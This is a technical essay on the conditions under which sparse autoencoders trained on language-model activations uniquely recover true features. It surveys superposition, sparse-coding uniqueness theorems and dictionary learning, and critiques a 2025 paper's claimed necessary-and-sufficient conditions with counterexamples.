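# When sparse autoencoders recover unique, true features: conditions, proofs and failures

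## What a sparse autoencoder does and what unique recovery means

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one to split those signals into parts a person can interpret. When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long vector of numbers called an activation. The individual entries, or neurons, are usually hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's autoencoder rewrote each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and the typical direction was much easier to interpret than the typical neuron.

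Researchers now use such lists to label what a model represents and to steer its behaviour. In both cases, they assume that the list reflects the model itself and that no very different list would have fitted the data equally well. Identifiability theory studies when the data rule out such alternatives. Its classical theorems come from work on sparse coding. In 2025, theorists claimed that three conditions (very sparse true features, sparse codes and enough latents) are necessary and sufficient for a sparse autoencoder to recover the features behind its data.

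### The data model and superposition

A proof of recovery needs a statement of where the activations come from. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a vector x of n true features. Each entry measures how strongly one property is present in the input ("mentions a bridge", say). No entry is negative, and most are zero: each is zero independently with probability S, so S close to 1 means very sparse features. The network stores x in a layer with n_p dimensions as

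x_p = W_p x,

where column i of the matrix W_p is the direction belonging to feature i. The autoencoder receives the activation x_p and has no access to x or W_p.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term superposition for the case where the number of features, n, is larger than the number of dimensions, n_p. A space of n_p dimensions has room for only n_p mutually perpendicular directions, so some pairs of features must have a non-zero inner product, called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

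For example, suppose a plane contains three features: the first points right, along e1 = (1, 0), the second up, along e2 = (0, 1), and the third down, along −e2. Features two and three share the vertical axis, with interference −1. If they never occur together, "up" always means feature two and "down" always means feature three, so the network can store three features in two dimensions without ambiguity. When they do occur together, they cancel, and the activation keeps only their difference. In higher dimensions, far more features can fit because directions can be nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each feature must remain readable by a linear operation.

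### Encoder, decoder and loss

The autoencoder's encoder turns the activation into a code z, a vector with one value for each hidden unit, or latent. Its decoder multiplies z by a matrix D, the dictionary, to produce the reconstruction D z. The columns of D are called atoms. The number of latents is the width. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. The latents that are non-zero on a given input form its support, and a code with at most k non-zero entries is k-sparse.

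In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the two halves are

z = ReLU(W_enc(x_p − b_pre) + b_enc) and x̂_p = D z + b_pre,

where W_enc is the encoder's weight matrix, the b terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code:

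‖x_p − x̂_p‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The second term, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the latents' absolute values, and it pushes the latents towards zero. The TopK autoencoder of Gao and colleagues drops this penalty and instead fixes the sparsity in advance by keeping the k largest latents and setting the others to zero.

Suppose training has found the right dictionary for the three features in the plane, with atoms e1, e2 and −e2, and the encoder is the transpose of that dictionary, without offsets. Take an input whose true features are (0.5, 0, 0.8). The layer's activation is 0.5·e1 + 0.8·(−e2) = (0.5, −0.8). The encoder takes the inner product of this activation with each atom, giving (0.5, −0.8, 0.8). ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, which recovers the true features (0.5, 0, 0.8), and the decoder returns (0.5, −0.8) exactly. TopK with k = 2 gives the same code. With k = 1, it keeps only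 the 0.8 and leaves a squared error of 0.25.

The L1 penalty has a different drawback, which is that it shrinks the active latents. With λ = 0.2, the code with the lowest loss is (0.4, 0, 0.7), because reducing each active latent by 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.04 and raises the error by only 0.02. Trained autoencoders also show this shrinkage. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) kept an L1 autoencoder's support fixed and refitted only the magnitudes, which rose by nearly a quarter on average. The same refit did not change the average magnitude in a TopK autoencoder.

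In an example from Cui and colleagues, all three features are active, with values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The encoder computes (0.5, 0.2, −0.2), which ReLU turns into (0.5, 0.2, 0). The strongest feature has fallen from 1.0 to 0.2 and the second strongest from 0.8 to 0, but the decoder still returns exactly (0.5, 0.2). The loss compares the activation with its reconstruction and has no term for the true features, so even a perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that the autoencoder recovered them.

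### Two explanations of the same data

The trouble goes deeper than one unlucky input. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, any invertible matrix M turns one explanation of the data into another:

x_p = W_p x = (W_p M)(M⁻¹ x).

For example, suppose one dictionary contains e1 and e2, and another contains e1 and e1 + e2. The activation (3, 2) is 3·e1 + 2·e2 in the first and 1·e1 + 2·(e1 + e2) in the second. More generally, any point (a, b) in the plane can be written as a·e1 + b·e2 or as (a − b)·e1 + b·(e1 + e2). Both dictionaries reconstruct every point with zero error, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them, however much data we collect.

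Choosing between the two dictionaries requires a further criterion, which in sparse coding is sparsity. If all the activations lie on the two axes, sparsity favors the first dictionary, which describes each activation with a single atom. The rival needs two atoms for (0, 2), namely −2·e1 + 2·(e1 + e2). If the activations lay along e1 and the diagonal instead, sparsity would favor the rival. If they fill the plane evenly, it favors neither. Sparsity also isn't enough without a limit on width. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 can put an atom wherever there is an activation and reconstruct everything perfectly without revealing any structure.

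Some differences between two solutions don't matter. The order of the latents is arbitrary. Doubling an atom's length and halving its code values leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and fixing every atom at length one removes that freedom. An autoencoder wider than the number of true features may have spare latents that stay at zero, so Cui and colleagues count recovery as successful up to reordering and padding with zeros. If codes can be negative, flipping the signs of both an atom and its code values also makes no difference.

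A dictionary and its codes are identifiable when every other solution that obeys the same constraints and reproduces the same data differs from them only in the order and positive scaling of the features, or in spare latents. With nonnegative codes and no spare latents, D z = W_p x on all inputs must imply D = W_p P Λ and z = Λ⁻¹ Pᵀ x, where P reorders the features and Λ rescales them by positive factors. Identifiability depends on the constraints as well as the data. For example, a theorem that compares only dictionaries of the correct size does not rule out a smaller or larger one, and in practice nobody knows the correct size. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) handles an unknown number of features by identifying the minimal set that accounts for the data.

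### Four questions under one word

Writers on sparse autoencoders use "identifiable" for different properties that can fail separately. One is that the dictionary is unique, as just described. Another is that the code is unique once the dictionary is known. The three features in the plane lack this second property. Even someone who knows that the atoms are e1, e2 and −e2 cannot tell the code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) from (0.5, 0.2, 0), because adding the same amount to the second and third entries leaves the activation unchanged.

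Two different k-sparse codes can produce the same activation only if the dictionary maps their difference, which has at most 2k non-zero entries, to zero. The restricted isometry property for 2k entries rules this out because it means the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every code with at most 2k non-zero entries. Without such a property, the code may not be unique even when the dictionary is fixed. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally accurately but activate different latents.

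A unique code still has to be computed, which classical sparse coding does by running an iterative search for every input. An autoencoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a simple non-linear step, using weights it learned beforehand. The amortisation gap is how far the resulting code falls short of the optimal one. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), closing the gap requires an encoder that is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the standard encoder is not expressive enough to do this for all k-sparse inputs when k is at least 2 and there are more features than dimensions, even where the correct code is unique. Before the non-linear step, the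 encoder's outputs span at most n_p of the n dimensions in which the true codes lie, and a non-linearity that acts on one latent at a time cannot recover all the true codes from them. The theorem concerns all k-sparse inputs at once, so an encoder could still do well on a narrower distribution.

The same distinction separates linearly represented features from linearly accessible ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million features with 100 active at a time. Going by the leading terms of the known bounds, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, and a linear read-out needs about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions.

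Bricken and colleagues had a reason to doubt that a stronger encoder is always better. Exact sparse recovery is computationally intractable, and the language model itself is surely not performing it, so a powerful solver might extract features that are present in the activations but that the model cannot use. A weak encoder, similar in design to the model's own layers, is less likely to do this. How much the amortisation gap matters therefore depends on whether the aim is to find all the features in the activations or only those the model can use.

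Finally, most recovery theorems describe the global minimum of a loss, but training by gradient descent can stop at a local minimum instead. On synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an iterative solver the true dictionary and got nearly perfect recovery at every size they tried. When they gave it the dictionary that an autoencoder had learned, it did hardly better than the autoencoder's own encoder. The poor recovery in those tests therefore came from the learned dictionary, but the tests don't show whether training failed to reach the lowest loss or whether a wrong dictionary had the lowest loss.

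### Recovering the truth and merely agreeing

The true features of a real language model are unavailable, so researchers often check whether separately trained autoencoders find the same dictionary and codes. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish this agreement from recovery of the true features. A method has statistical identifiability if every optimal run yields the same representation up to harmless changes, and structural identifiability if every optimal run yields the representation that generated the data. They say the two are confused because statisticians and econometricians had long used "identifiable" in these two senses.

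If recovery is guaranteed, different runs must agree. Suppose runs A and B each match the truth after a harmless change. Then applying B's change and undoing A's turns B into A. If each run is only within δ of the truth, the triangle inequality puts the two within a fixed multiple of δ of each other. So if optimal runs persistently disagree, recovery is not guaranteed, though one of them may still match the truth by chance.

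Agreement between runs does not imply that they found the true features. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. With enough data, every fit returns the same slope, even though the curve has no single slope. Similarly, every autoencoder run that learns the atoms e1, e2 and −e2 and uses the transposed encoder will assign the code (0.5, 0.2, 0) to an input whose true features are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). Agreement is still worth measuring because low agreement can reveal a failure even when the true features are unknown.

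### Whether there are true features to recover

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a language model's activations are sparse sums of feature directions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) postulate this, along with a sparse code and a well-behaved dictionary, and derive a uniqueness theorem. They say that the theorem does not prove that such features exist, and that such a strong conclusion might even count as evidence against the premise. Bricken and colleagues also left open whether models are composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

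The linear representation hypothesis is plausible partly because most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and a later layer can use a single multiplication to read a feature stored along a direction. Experiments also find such directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear read-outs of whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but read-outs of "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening one direction steered the model's text towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

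The same survey lists counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric layers. Frequently mentioned relations, such as country and capital, tend to be linear, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, do not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, is almost certainly false for transformer language models, though many features are close enough to linear for linear methods to be useful. The weak version, that some features are linear, is hard to refute because, as Lee and colleagues object, a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the linear features.

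The weak version is not enough for identifiability, because the equation x_p = W_p x must account for the whole activation and cannot include a circular feature or an unstructured remainder. The Othello result adds a further difficulty, since the conclusion about linearity depended on which features the experimenters looked for.

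## Classical theorems on when a sparse decomposition is unique

The classical uniqueness theorems come from signal processing, and the simplest of them assume that the dictionary is known. Suppose the dictionary D has m atoms that span a space of n_p dimensions, with m larger than n_p. Every activation x_p then has infinitely many codes z with D z = x_p. Uniqueness means that at most one of these codes is k-sparse.

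### Spark

A set of atoms is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero with at least one non-zero weight. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) shows that if an activation has a code with fewer than spark/2 non-zero entries, every other code for it has more. A code is k-sparse if it has at most k non-zero entries. Every k-sparse code is the only k-sparse code for its activation exactly when every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent.

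The proof again uses the fact that two k-sparse codes for the same activation differ by a vector that has at most 2k non-zero entries and that D maps to zero. If every 2k atoms are independent, that vector must be zero, so the two codes are the same. For the converse, Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, start from a weighted sum of atoms that equals zero and move some of its terms to the other side of the equation. If the sum has at most 2k terms, moving half of them leaves at most k on each side, so the weights on the two sides are different k-sparse codes for the same activation.

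The atoms e1, e2 and (e1 + e2)/√2 in the plane have a spark of 3, because any two are linearly independent but all three are dependent. Codes are therefore unique when they have one non-zero entry but not when they have two. The earlier dictionary e1, e2 and −e2 has a spark of only 2, because its last two atoms sum to zero. Even 1-sparse codes are ambiguous in that dictionary, since the activation (0, 1) is both 1 times e2 and −1 times −e2.

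A ReLU autoencoder could not produce the second of those codes, because its latents are never negative. For nonnegative codes, the same proof gives a weaker requirement: k-sparse codes are unique unless some weighted sum of dictionary vectors cancels to zero with at most k positive and at most k negative weights. The sum e2 + (−e2) has two positive weights, so it makes codes ambiguous only when k is at least 2. The spark condition is therefore sufficient for nonnegative codes but stricter than necessary.

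The spark can be at most n_p + 1, since any n_p + 1 vectors in n_p dimensions are dependent. If the dictionary's entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the spark reaches this maximum with probability 1. For 4,096 such random atoms in 768 dimensions, the spark is 769, and every code with up to 384 non-zero entries is unique.

A trained dictionary is not random, however. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that deciding whether a dictionary meets the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

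### Coherence

A test that uses only pairs of atoms is easier to compute. The coherence μ of a dictionary with unit-length atoms is the largest absolute inner product, or interference, between two different atoms.

Coherence limits how few atoms can cancel. Suppose a weighted sum of p atoms is zero, and let c be the largest of the weights in absolute value. Take the inner product of the sum with the atom that carries this weight. That atom contributes c, and each of the other p − 1 atoms contributes at most μ|c|. They can cancel c only if (p − 1)μ is at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and k-sparse codes are unique whenever

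k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The Welch bound limits how small μ can be when there are more atoms than dimensions:

μ ≥ √((m − n_p) / (n_p(m − 1))).

For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the right-hand side is √(3,328 / (768 × 4,095)), or about 0.0325. Even for a perfectly spread dictionary, 1/μ is therefore at most 30.7, so k must be below 15.9. This guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 15, while the spark of a random dictionary guarantees it up to k = 384.

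Real dictionaries have higher coherence than the Welch bound. A single pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.5 limits the guarantee to k = 1, regardless of the other 4,094 atoms. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, which guarantees only k = 1, whereas a coherence at the Welch bound of 0.071 would have given a guarantee up to k = 7. Two standard methods still recovered randomly generated codes with up to 26 non-zero entries from the activations. The dictionary's spark was 101, so codes with up to 50 non-zero entries were unique.

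The two methods were orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time and refits the code each time, and basis pursuit, which picks the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute values. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, but both methods provably find it when its number of nonzero entries is below the coherence limit. The coherence guarantee is attractive mainly because one easily computed number gives a sparsity limit that ensures both that the code is unique and that these methods find it.

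Coherence also affects how much reconstruction error can change the recovered code. Suppose the true code reconstructs the activation to within a distance δ, and we choose the sparsest code that is at least as accurate as δ requires. Bruckstein and colleagues also prove that the squared distance between the two codes is at most 4δ² / (1 − μ(2k − 1)). This bound grows quickly as k nears the limit. With μ = 0.0325, the chosen code lies within about 3.2δ of the true one at k = 10 and within about 8.4δ at k = 15.

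### Restricted isometry

The coherence argument is pessimistic because it takes the worst pair of atoms and assumes that all the interference adds up in the same direction. In a random dictionary the inner products have mixed signs and largely cancel. Restricted isometry takes account of this by measuring whole groups of atoms. Candes and Tao define the constant δ_k as the smallest number for which

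(1 − δ_k)‖z‖² ≤ ‖D z‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖z‖²

holds for every k-sparse code z. A δ_2k below 1 is enough to make k-sparse codes unique. Under a stricter condition (δ_k + δ_2k + δ_3k < 1/4 is enough), basis pursuit finds the right code.

For random dictionaries, this approach guarantees recovery up to a k that grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, whereas the coherence limit grows only with the square root of that number. But the constant of proportionality in the early proofs was very small. With half as many dimensions as atoms, Candes and Tao guaranteed recovery only when at most 0.023% of the code's entries were non-zero. For 4,096 atoms that is less than one entry, while the coherence guarantee for an ideally spread dictionary of the same size allows 32. Candes and Tao called their own bounds overly pessimistic, and in their experiments recovery worked with up to about 17% of entries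 non-zero, or some 700 of the 4,096.

Later work found the actual limit for random dictionaries. As the problem grows, the probability that basis pursuit finds the sparsest code tends to 1 below a threshold number of nonzero entries and to 0 above it. For m atoms in n_p dimensions, Bruckstein and colleagues give this threshold as n_p / (2 ln(m/n_p)) when m is much larger than n_p. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the formula gives about 230, but it is only a rough guide at this ratio. The result holds for typical codes, so basis pursuit may still fail on a few codes below the threshold.

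Restricted isometry is still hard to verify for a particular trained dictionary. Computing δ_2k exactly means checking every group of 2k atoms, and Garfinkle and Hillar note that even deciding whether the lower bound is above zero is NP-hard. In practice, one can assume the property, prove it for random dictionaries, or use coherence instead.

### When the dictionary is unknown

If the dictionary must also be learned, a rival solution can change both the atoms and the codes. The true dictionary W_p and a rival dictionary D each have m atoms as columns. The theorems give conditions under which D must equal W_p, up to the order and scale of its columns, whenever D z′ = W_p z on all the data and every code is k-sparse. The scale factors may be negative because these theorems allow codes of either sign.

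*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) gives an early uniqueness theorem. It requires that W_p satisfies the spark condition and that every activation uses exactly k features. There are C(m,k) ways to choose k features out of m, and each of these sets, called supports, must occur in at least k + 1 activations. To rule out coincidences, the theorem also requires that any k + 1 activations with the same support span k dimensions, and that any k + 1 that do not all share a support span k + 1. For 10 features and k = 2, 135 activations suffice, three for each of the 45 supports.

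The theorem rules out only rival dictionaries that, together with their codes, meet similar conditions. This restriction is serious because a training algorithm does not guarantee that its dictionary satisfies the spark condition.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed this restriction. Their rival can be any dictionary with m atoms, combined with any k-sparse codes. They constructed a set of

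N = k · C(m,k)²

codes such that every true dictionary with the spark condition produces data with only one sparse explanation. For m = 10 and k = 2, N is 2 × 45² = 4,050. For m = 4,096 and k = 40, there are about 3 × 10^96 supports and N is about 4 × 10^194. With random codes and a fixed true dictionary, they need only (k + 1) · C(m,k) activations, the same number as Aharon and colleagues, and the result holds with probability 1.

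### Matching planes and intersecting them

The proof by Hillar and Sommer is easiest to follow for k = 1. Every activation is then a multiple of one true atom. The rival dictionary must also represent it with one atom, which has to be parallel to the true one. Two true atoms cannot share a rival atom, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition excludes. Since both dictionaries have m atoms, the atoms must match one to one.

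For k = 2 and m = 10, each pair of true atoms spans a plane, and the data contain 90 activations in each of the 45 planes. Each activation is also a combination of two atoms from the rival dictionary, which has only 45 pairs. So at least two of the 90 activations in each true plane must use the same rival pair. These two activations are not parallel, by construction, so they span both the true plane and the plane of the rival pair, which must be the same plane. The 45 true planes are all different, and there are only 45 rival pairs, so the matching is one to one.

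Two rival planes that share a rival atom d match two different true planes, so both true planes contain d. By the spark condition, two different true planes meet only at zero unless they share an atom, in which case they meet along that atom's line. So d must be parallel to a true atom. Repeating this for every rival atom recovers the whole dictionary, and the spark condition then makes the codes unique too.

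With larger k, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces. Intersecting them lowers the dimension by one at a time until only lines remain.

The argument also shows why the data must contain varied combinations of features. If features 1 and 2 only occur together, the data determine the plane they span, but no second plane intersects it along either atom, so any two independent directions in that plane fit equally well. The argument also requires a known limit on k. For activations on the two axes of the plane, raising the limit from 1 to 2 allows the earlier rival dictionary, e1 and e1 + e2, to fit again.

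### Noise, spare atoms and fewer combinations

No real data set contains all 3 × 10^96 supports, and a learned dictionary never reconstructs activations perfectly. Garfinkle and Hillar extended the theorem to cover fewer supports and imperfect reconstruction. If the rival dictionary reproduces every activation to within ε, and ε is small enough, each recovered atom lies within C₁ε of a true atom after reordering and rescaling. The constant C₁ depends on the dictionary and the codes, and its formula is explicit but hard to compute in general. C₁ε bounds the error under the worst possible noise, so typical noise may cause less error.

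They also showed that the data need not contain every support. It is enough for every feature to occur in the same number r of supports, with no other feature occurring in all r of them. For example, suppose 4,096 features are arranged in a 64 × 64 grid and the supports are its rows and columns. Each feature lies in one row and one column, which meet only there, so 128 supports identify all the features at k = 64. For other values of k, the features can be arranged in a circle, with every run of k neighbors as a support, which gives m supports.

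With fewer supports, the true dictionary does not have to satisfy the full spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms, e1 to e5 and e1 + e3 + e5, arranged in a circle so that only neighbors occur together. The first, third, fifth and sixth atoms are linearly dependent, so 2-sparse codes are not unique in general. But the ambiguous combinations never appear in the data, and the data still determine the dictionary.

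If the rival dictionary has s more atoms than the true one, the theorem still guarantees the recovery of m − (r − 1)s true atoms, as long as this number is positive. In the grid, r is 2, so a rival with 1,000 spare atoms must contain at least 3,096 of the 4,096 true ones. In the circular arrangement with k = 40, r is 40, so each spare atom lowers the guaranteed number by 39, and the theorem guarantees nothing with more than 105 spare atoms. These are worst-case figures, and a rival may well contain more of the true atoms.

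The number of supports is now manageable, but the proof still needs an unmanageable number of activations for each support, more than (k − 1) · C(m,k). This is because it needs k activations whose codes in the rival share a support, and the rival could spread its codes over all C(m,k) of its supports. The table compares the numbers of activations that suffice when the rival has the correct size.

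| Theorem | Activations | m = 10, k = 2 | m = 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues, restricted rivals | (k + 1) · C(m,k) | 135 | 1 × 10^98 |
| Hillar and Sommer, codes fixed in advance | k · C(m,k)² | 4,050 | 4 × 10^194 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, circular supports | m(k − 1) · C(m,k) + m | 460 | 5 × 10^101 |

All these numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. In simulations with small sets of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the probability of success approached 1 at a small fraction of their theoretical number.

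Counting equations and unknowns suggests that the true requirement might be far lower than the numbers in the table. Each activation in 768 dimensions supplies 768 equations and, ignoring the choice of support, introduces 40 unknown code values. That leaves 728 equations per activation to determine the 4,096 × 768 entries of the dictionary, so about 4,300 activations could be enough. *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima, 2013) obtains the same formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that relies on unproved steps. The estimate assumes very large random dictionaries, random codes, and a learner who knows both distributions and can compute the optimal estimate. Real features are unlikely to be this random, but the estimate makes it plausible that the astronomical numbers in the table come from the worst-case proofs and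 not from the problem itself.

### From the best sparse fit to a trained autoencoder

Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to any method that reconstructs the data with k-sparse codes, regardless of its encoder. A TopK autoencoder with the correct width and k, and with zero error on sufficiently varied data, would therefore have to contain the true dictionary. But the amortisation gap usually prevents zero error, even when the decoder contains the true dictionary. A different dictionary might suit the encoder better and leave less error.

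The noise theorem does not close this gap, because it requires a small error on every activation. An autoencoder minimises the average error, so it can still make large errors on rare combinations of features. A weak encoder's errors also don't shrink as the data become cleaner.

The loss is a separate problem because its L1 penalty shrinks the active latents, so minimising the loss generally doesn't give an exact reconstruction. The penalty also measures the size of a code's entries, whereas the classical theorems count how many are non-zero. Garfinkle and Hillar cover a related objective, minimising the total number of non-zero entries over the data set for a given error limit. With more activations per support, the same recovery guarantees apply, but only to the optimal solution.

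In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass studied the L1 objective directly. They minimised the sum of the codes' absolute values over all dictionaries with unit-length atoms and all codes that reconstruct the data exactly. This objective has many local minima, so they distinguished global from local identifiability. Global identifiability means that the true dictionary is the only global minimum, up to the order and sign of its atoms. Local identifiability means that the true dictionary is a local minimum, so an optimiser that starts close enough will find it.

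They proved local identifiability for square dictionaries with sufficiently low coherence, assuming that each feature is active independently with a fixed probability and has a normally distributed value when active. The number of activations only had to grow like m log m, far more slowly than the number of supports, and many of the activations could be not sparse at all. In one two-dimensional experiment with 1,000 activations, each feature was active 70% of the time, so both were active in about half of the data. The objective's only local minima were still the true dictionary with its atoms in either order. This is encouraging for L1 minimisation, but a square dictionary has only as many atoms as dimensions, so these results don't cover superposition.

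In *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, Schnass later studied when a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is a local minimum of a different objective, the one behind the popular K-SVD algorithm. The analysis assumes that the atoms form a tight frame, meaning that together they cover all directions evenly, which may not be true of a language model's features.

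*On the Sample Complexity of Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Seibert, Kleinsteuber and colleagues, 2014) bounds the difference between a dictionary's average loss on n training examples and its expected loss on new ones. The bound shrinks roughly like √(log n / n) and holds for every dictionary at once, true or false, so with enough data the training loss ranks dictionaries almost as the expected loss does. If a false dictionary has the lowest expected loss, more training data therefore makes it more likely to be selected.

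## The claim that three conditions are necessary and sufficient

More training data helps only if the true dictionary has the lowest expected loss, so theorists have to work out which weights minimise that loss. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for a simplified autoencoder in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*. They claimed that three conditions are together sufficient for the autoencoder to recover the true features uniquely, and that each is necessary: the true features are extremely sparse, the autoencoder has a sparse activation function such as ReLU or TopK, and it has at least as many latents as there are true features.

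That preprint dates from June 2025. The revised version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, no longer calls the conditions necessary and sufficient. The mathematics in both versions is simple enough to check by hand, and several steps need repair.

### A simplified autoencoder

The data follow the model introduced at the start: n nonnegative features, each zero independently with probability S, and an activation x_p = W_p x with fewer dimensions than features. The autoencoder is

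z = σ(W_m x_p) and x̂_p = W_mᵀ z,

where W_m has one row for each of the n_m latents and σ is ReLU or TopK. The decoder is the transpose of the encoder, an arrangement known as tied weights. There are no offsets and no L1 penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error

L(W_m) = E‖W_p x − W_mᵀ σ(W_m W_p x)‖².

The standard autoencoder described earlier has offsets and separate encoder and decoder weights. However, according to *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), earlier theoretical work on sparse autoencoders covered only tied weights. Leaving out the L1 penalty matters more. Cui and colleagues point out that TopK autoencoders don't use one, but without a penalty, the loss of a ReLU autoencoder doesn't favor codes with few active latents.

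The June version states two theorems:

- Optimality: if n_m ≥ n and S → 1, then W_m = (W_p, 0)ᵀ minimises the loss. The zeros stand for spare latents.
- Uniqueness: if n_m = n and S → 1, then W_m = W_pᵀ is the only minimiser.

The third condition requires at least n latents, but the uniqueness theorem requires exactly n. Reordering the latents always gives another minimiser, as the 2026 version notes. For ReLU, the theorem also has exceptions beyond reordering, even with exactly n latents.

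### One active feature at a time

The proof relies on the fact that, as S approaches 1, inputs with two active features become much rarer than inputs with one. The probability that a non-zero input has exactly one active feature is

n S^(n−1) (1 − S) / (1 − S^n),

which tends to 1. For n = 200, it is 31% at S = 0.99, 90% at S = 0.999 and 99% at S = 0.9999. In the last case, about 98% of all inputs contain no feature at all.

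Suppose only feature i is active, with value x_i. The activation is x_i w_i, where w_i is column i of W_p. With W_m = W_pᵀ, latent j receives x_i times the inner product of w_j and w_i. For j = i, this is x_i if w_i has length one. Every other latent receives x_i times an interference, so ReLU sets them all to zero if no interference is positive. The code is then exactly x, and the decoder returns x_i w_i without error. The earlier directions e1, e2 and −e2 are an example.

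To prove the optimality theorem, Cui and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features. Inputs with no active features add no loss. Inputs with one contribute a term proportional to n S^(n−1) (1 − S), which W_pᵀ reduces to zero. The proof drops the remainder, which comes from inputs with several active features and is of order (1 − S)². The theorem therefore describes the limit as S approaches 1. At any S below 1, the remainder is still present and can move the minimum away from W_pᵀ.

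The 2026 version adds the claim that, under extreme sparsity, the autoencoder returns x "for arbitrary x". The proof guarantees this only for inputs with one active feature. The same weights still turn (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) into (0.5, 0.2, 0), however rare such an input is.

### The missing condition on interference

Both proofs in the June version use an assumption about the sign of the interference for ReLU, but neither theorem states it. Without that assumption, the optimality theorem is false. A counterexample uses the feature directions e1, e2 and (0.6, 0.8), which all have length one. When only feature three is active, with value 1, W_pᵀ produces the code (0.6, 0.8, 1), and the decoder returns (1.2, 1.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder with one latent along e1, one along e2 and a third that always stays at zero reconstructs every input exactly, because no activation has a negative entry.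 It has no latent for feature three, even though all three conditions hold. S can be as close to 1 as we like, the activation function is ReLU, and there are three latents for three features.

Cui and colleagues had reason to expect negative interference because they took W_p from a trained toy network of the kind Elhage and colleagues had studied, where features that share dimensions often point away from each other. In the 2026 version, both theorems explicitly require non-positive interference.

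That requirement limits the number of features, because at most 2d non-zero vectors in d dimensions can have pairwise non-positive inner products. Robert Rankin proved this in 1955, and Naszódi and Polyanskii give a short proof in *Perron and Frobenius meet Carathéodory* (2019).

Suppose n unit vectors in d dimensions have no positive inner products with one another. Collect all the inner products in an n × n matrix G and let H = I − G, so that H has zeros on its diagonal and no negative entries. G has rank at most d and no negative eigenvalues. At least n − d of its eigenvalues are therefore zero, which means that at least n − d eigenvalues of H equal 1 and none is larger. For a matrix without negative entries, Frobenius's theorem says that the largest eigenvalue is also the largest in absolute value. The other d eigenvalues of H are therefore at least −1. All the eigenvalues together add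 up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so

0 ≥ (n − d) − d,

and n is at most 2d. The d coordinate axes, each taken in both directions, reach this limit.

For a ReLU autoencoder, the theorems thus cover at most 2n_p features. Cui and colleagues' synthetic test has 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. Any 41 features that the toy network stores in that space must include a pair with positive interference. If the network drops some features instead, no autoencoder can recover them from the activations. In a language model layer with 768 dimensions, the limit is 1,536 features, far fewer than the latents researchers usually train on such a layer.

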